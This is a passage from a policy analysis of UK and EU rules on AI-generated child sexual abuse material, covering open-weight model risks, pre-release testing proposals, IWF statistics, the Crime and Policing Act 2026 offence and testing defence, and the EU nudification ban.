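Two companies could therefore offer the same image model under different rules. Ofcom can expect a company that adds a public gallery to deal with CSAM on the service, while the Act may not apply at all to a company that shows each picture only to the person who requested it. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* quotes Ofcom as saying that images a chatbot creates without searching the internet are "not generally in scope".

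Ofcom interpreted the law this way in December 2025, when the government was considering changes to it. Murray did not announce any extension to private image generators in November 2026. The new measures therefore apply to some generative AI services because of their sharing features, but don't appear to create a general duty on AI developers to use hash lists.

For covered AI services, the recommendation on unidentified CSAM may matter more than hash matching because it could catch newly generated images when users share them. Neither measure appears to govern how developers choose training data or what people do with models they have downloaded.

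## Open models and testing before release, 2023 to 2026

Neither the IWF's lists nor Ofcom's measures can check what someone does with an open-weight model on their own computer. The IWF has warned about open models since 2023, and it now wants the law to make developers test their models before release.

### From a warning to a proposed AI Bill

In September 2023, Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, said that offenders on dark web forums were discussing open models and how to get realistic images from them (Milmo, 2023, *Paedophiles using open source AI to create child sexual abuse content*). The IWF had confirmed little such material at the time. Over five weeks that summer, it investigated 29 reports of pages with suspected AI-made CSAM and found that seven contained it.

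In February 2025 the IWF asked AI companies for "rigorous testing to ensure models do not have the capabilities to generate CSAM". Swirsky (2025) wrote in *Global leaders and AI developers can act now to prioritise child safety* that the UK government's planned AI Bill was the best place for such safeguards.

A month later Sexton gave evidence to the MPs examining a different bill, the Crime and Policing Bill. He concentrated on models that offenders had already fine-tuned, according to the IWF's *AI giving offenders ‘DIY child sexual abuse’ tool* (2025). The charity had found 128 of them in one instance, each trained on a specific victim. UK law banned AI-made CSAM but not the models, so people could share them freely. Sexton hoped a new offence would help the IWF get the models taken down. He also thought some people broke the law only because they were confused about it.

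The IWF was still calling for an AI Bill in March 2026. The IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) lists four measures it should include:

- mandatory testing before a system goes on the market, to ensure that nobody can adapt it to generate CSAM
- protections built in from the start that make abuse technically harder
- strong policies and technology to detect and prevent CSAM
- use of the Hash List and URL List to keep known CSAM out of training data.

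The 2024 pledge that several developers adopted already covered much of this, but no regulator could hold them to it.

The IWF objects to developers releasing models without testing them, but it doesn't appear to have opposed open release itself. It accepted Stability AI, whose business depends on open-weight models, as a Member, and none of the four measures singles out open models. In practice, a testing requirement could have nearly the same effect as opposing open release, because an open-weight image model might never pass the test the IWF describes.

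### Can a developer show that nobody could adapt its model?

If a developer learns after launch that its image generator can produce CSAM, and the model runs only on the company's servers, the company can block the requests, close accounts and retrain the model. If it has published the weights, those steps protect only its own service. Everyone who downloaded the model still has it and can fine-tune it without the developer's knowledge, so the developer's last chance to act on that version is before release. Ian Hogarth, then chair of the UK government's AI taskforce, told a House of Lords committee in September 2023 that nobody could reverse the release of an open model, as Milmo reported.

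This is a good reason to test before release, but it doesn't make the IWF's standard achievable. Suppose a tester sends a model 10,000 varied requests and gets no illegal image. By a standard statistical rule, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate on similar requests is below about 3 in 10,000. A million such requests could still produce up to about 300 illegal images. The test also covers only the version tested, and someone may fine-tune the model later.

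A tester could instead measure how much work it takes to adapt a model, though some offenders would be willing to do that work. Careful filtering of the training data should make adaptation harder because the model starts with less to build on, but it can't guarantee that later training won't add the ability.

Read literally, the IWF's first measure would rule out almost any capable open-weight image model, however careful its developer. The IWF may not intend this. Its second measure calls only for protections that make abuse harder, as does its press release from the same day, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). But in October 2026 Swirsky said that technology companies had a duty to build tools that nobody could use for such abuse, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026).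 A bill would have to choose between the two standards. If it required developers to make abuse harder, it would also have to define how much harder, and the IWF doesn't seem to have proposed a threshold.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that studies risks from advanced AI, warns in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that checks on base models before release "alone cannot fully prevent misuse". A base model is the original model, before anyone else fine-tunes it. AISI expects offenders to keep trying to misuse models after release, particularly open-weight models that they run themselves.

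AISI and Thorn therefore wrote a safety protocol for both developers and the sites that host models. It suggests that hosts monitor for misuse, control access and have a process for responding. This fills part of the gap, since a hosting site can remove a fine-tuned model that the original developer has no power over. The protocol is guidance, and it lists reliable detection of CSAM in training data and outputs among the unsolved problems.

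### The case for open models

Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey told the Guardian in 2023 that open models keep a few very large companies from controlling AI. He accepted that some people would misuse them, but thought others could adapt open software to help solve the problem. Hogarth was concerned that releasing a model is irreversible, but said closed systems also had problems with transparency and competition.

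LAION argues that outsiders can inspect open datasets and models and reproduce research that uses them. The discovery of CSAM links in LAION-5B supports this, since Thiel could search the dataset only because LAION had published it. But it supports open data more than open weights, because a developer could let outside researchers study a model without letting everyone download it, although the developer would then decide who gets access.

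Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the debate should focus on marginal risk, the extra harm an open model makes possible compared with closed models and other existing technology. For CSAM, the extra harm seems real. A hosted generator can refuse a request and ban the user, and editing photographs by hand takes time and skill. Neither method would easily have given offenders 128 reusable models of particular victims.

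The added risk of one more release is harder to judge because earlier open models are still in circulation. A new model adds little risk if it is no better than those, but the first to make convincing video could add a great deal. It would make sense to concentrate testing on the most capable image and video models rather than on every open release.

### What the IWF's figures count

In 2025 the IWF found 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse, 14% more than in 2024. The total included 3,440 videos, up from 13 the year before, according to the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026). (The IWF's March press release gives 3,443, with no explanation for the difference.) About 65% of the AI videos were category A, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos the IWF saw that year.

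The charity's figures are easy to misread because some are counts of reports and others are counts of items. An item is a single image or video, and a report is a web page that may contain one item or hundreds.

| Periods compared | Unit | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| January–October 2024 and 2025 | Reports (web pages) | 199 | 426 |
| January–October 2024 and 2025 | Images and videos | 6,459 | 5,560 |
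| All of 2024 and 2025 | Images and videos | about 7,040 | 8,029 |
| All of 2024 and 2025 | Videos only | 13 | 3,440 |
| All of 2025 and first half of 2026 | Still images only | 4,512 | 6,310 |

The figure of 7,040 is calculated from the 14% rise. The figures for January to October come from the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), whose headline said that reports had more than doubled. The number of web pages with AI-made CSAM did more than double, but the number of images and videos fell by 14%. If all the items came from those pages, the average page held about 32 in 2024 and 13 in 2025. The material also became more severe, as category A items rose from 2,621 to 3,086 even though the total fell.

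The full-year total for 2025 was still 14% higher than in 2024. About 2,470 of the 8,029 items would therefore date from November and December, unless the IWF later added some to its count for the earlier months.

Videos account for all of the increase in 2025. Almost all of the roughly 7,040 items in 2024 were still images, and the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025, to about 4,590.

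The IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it counted in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). The new figures exclude videos, InternetUA notes. Because 2025 was a low year for still images, the growth looks steeper than it would against 2024. Even so, if the rate held for the rest of the year, the 2026 total would be about 12,600, nearly 80% above the 2024 level.

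Children are also reporting more images of themselves that they believe someone has faked. Report Remove, a service that the IWF runs with the helpline Childline, received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

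These figures depend on what people report and where analysts look, and the published totals don't separate images made with open-weight models from those made on hosted services. The IWF has also linked some AI-made images directly to chatbot platforms. The rise is a reason for better safeguards generally, but the evidence against open models in particular comes mostly from the forum discussions and fine-tuned models that analysts have found.

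The IWF published a poll alongside its March 2026 figures. Savanta, a polling company, surveyed 2,204 UK adults online and weighted the results by age, gender, region and social grade. It found that 82% wanted the government to regulate so that AI systems are safe by design, and 78% agreed that companies should have to test for AI-related harms before releasing products. The IWF doesn't say who commissioned the poll, but presumably it did.

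With a sample of this size, the random error is only about two percentage points. The results are good evidence that people like the idea of testing, but weak evidence that they would support the strict version in the IWF's first measure, because the published results include no mention of drawbacks such as delays or fewer open models.

### The image-generator offence

The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Section 72 of the Act creates the offence that Sexton had asked for, with a maximum sentence of five years. It covers anyone who makes, adapts, possesses, supplies or offers to supply a "thing" for creating CSAM. A "thing" can be a program, a service or electronic information, which is broad enough to include a file of model weights.

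The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the model for. A person who fine-tunes a model on images of a victim commits it. The company that released the original model for general use presumably does not, even if that model could already produce CSAM. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the new law, states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The offence has no separate exemption for them, so their protection depends on how courts interpret "made or adapted for use". A model fine-tuned for adult pornography that also readily produces CSAM would be a harder case.

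The offence can also apply to a site that stores a user's model, unless the site didn't know what the model was and removed it promptly on finding out. A notice from the IWF would presumably give the site that knowledge, so ignoring the notice would risk prosecution. This is close to the takedown power Sexton wanted.

Under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offence takes effect only after ministers make regulations to start it, and the official text still marked it as "prospective" in late August. According to InternetUA, a government spokesperson said in October that the authorities had banned AI models used to generate such images. The spokesperson may have meant that the offence had since come into force, or only that the Act had passed.

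### Permission to test

Before the Act, a developer that tested whether its model could produce CSAM risked breaking the law, because a model that failed the test would create an illegal image. AISI says most companies relied on indirect and imperfect methods instead. The technology testing defence is meant to solve this. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, written in November 2025, it works in stages:

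1. Ministers draft regulations setting out the defence, and Parliament must approve them.
2. Ministers authorise particular organisations to test, without a further vote in Parliament.
3. The organisations test under set conditions and may have to pay fees. Ministers can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and the regulations can make a breach of the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

An authorised tester may check whether a model could be used to create CSAM and whether someone has adapted it for that purpose. The defence also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The Home Office minister Hanson explained in *L Hanson to L Davies of Gower* that the government had extended the defence to models that might give advice on grooming.

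The government named the IWF as a possible tester in November 2025, and the charity said in March 2026 that it was ready to help. It is unclear whether ministers have made the regulations, and the IWF doesn't appear to have announced an authorisation.

Developers won't have to use the defence even when it is fully working. A company may release a model untested, and the defence doesn't oblige a company that finds a problem to fix it. The NSPCC, a children's charity, argued from the start that testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* (2025). The IWF welcomed the defence, but wrote in its March 2026 proposals that permitting tests "is not the same as requiring them".

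This matters most for open-weight models. Once a developer has published one, authorised testers can test it without asking the developer, but by then offenders can download it too. Testing it before release requires the developer's cooperation, which a voluntary scheme can't guarantee.

If testing were mandatory, developers might have to wait, because AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations. A delay would hurt a university group more than a large company. A British rule would also be hard to enforce against a developer abroad who publishes weights on a foreign site. Testing only the most capable models would shorten the wait but wouldn't make the rule easier to enforce.

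Ministers may be able to impose some duties without an AI Bill. They could extend a range of Online Safety Act duties to providers of "AI services", according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. This could cover the private image generators that the Act currently misses. It would probably do little about a model running on someone's own computer, where no company is providing a service.

### The EU ban

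The EU has banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of people, since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated CSAM. EU legislators added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, through an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

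The IWF had asked for more than the amendment to the AI Act. In March 2026, its *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) called on the EU to criminalise AI-made CSAM in all its forms. The IWF wanted changes to criminal law, which legislators were still negotiating, whereas the AI Act mainly regulates the companies that supply and use AI systems. *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026) pressed the EU again in October, more than two months after the amendment took effect. The IWF doesn't appear to have published a response to the start of the ban.
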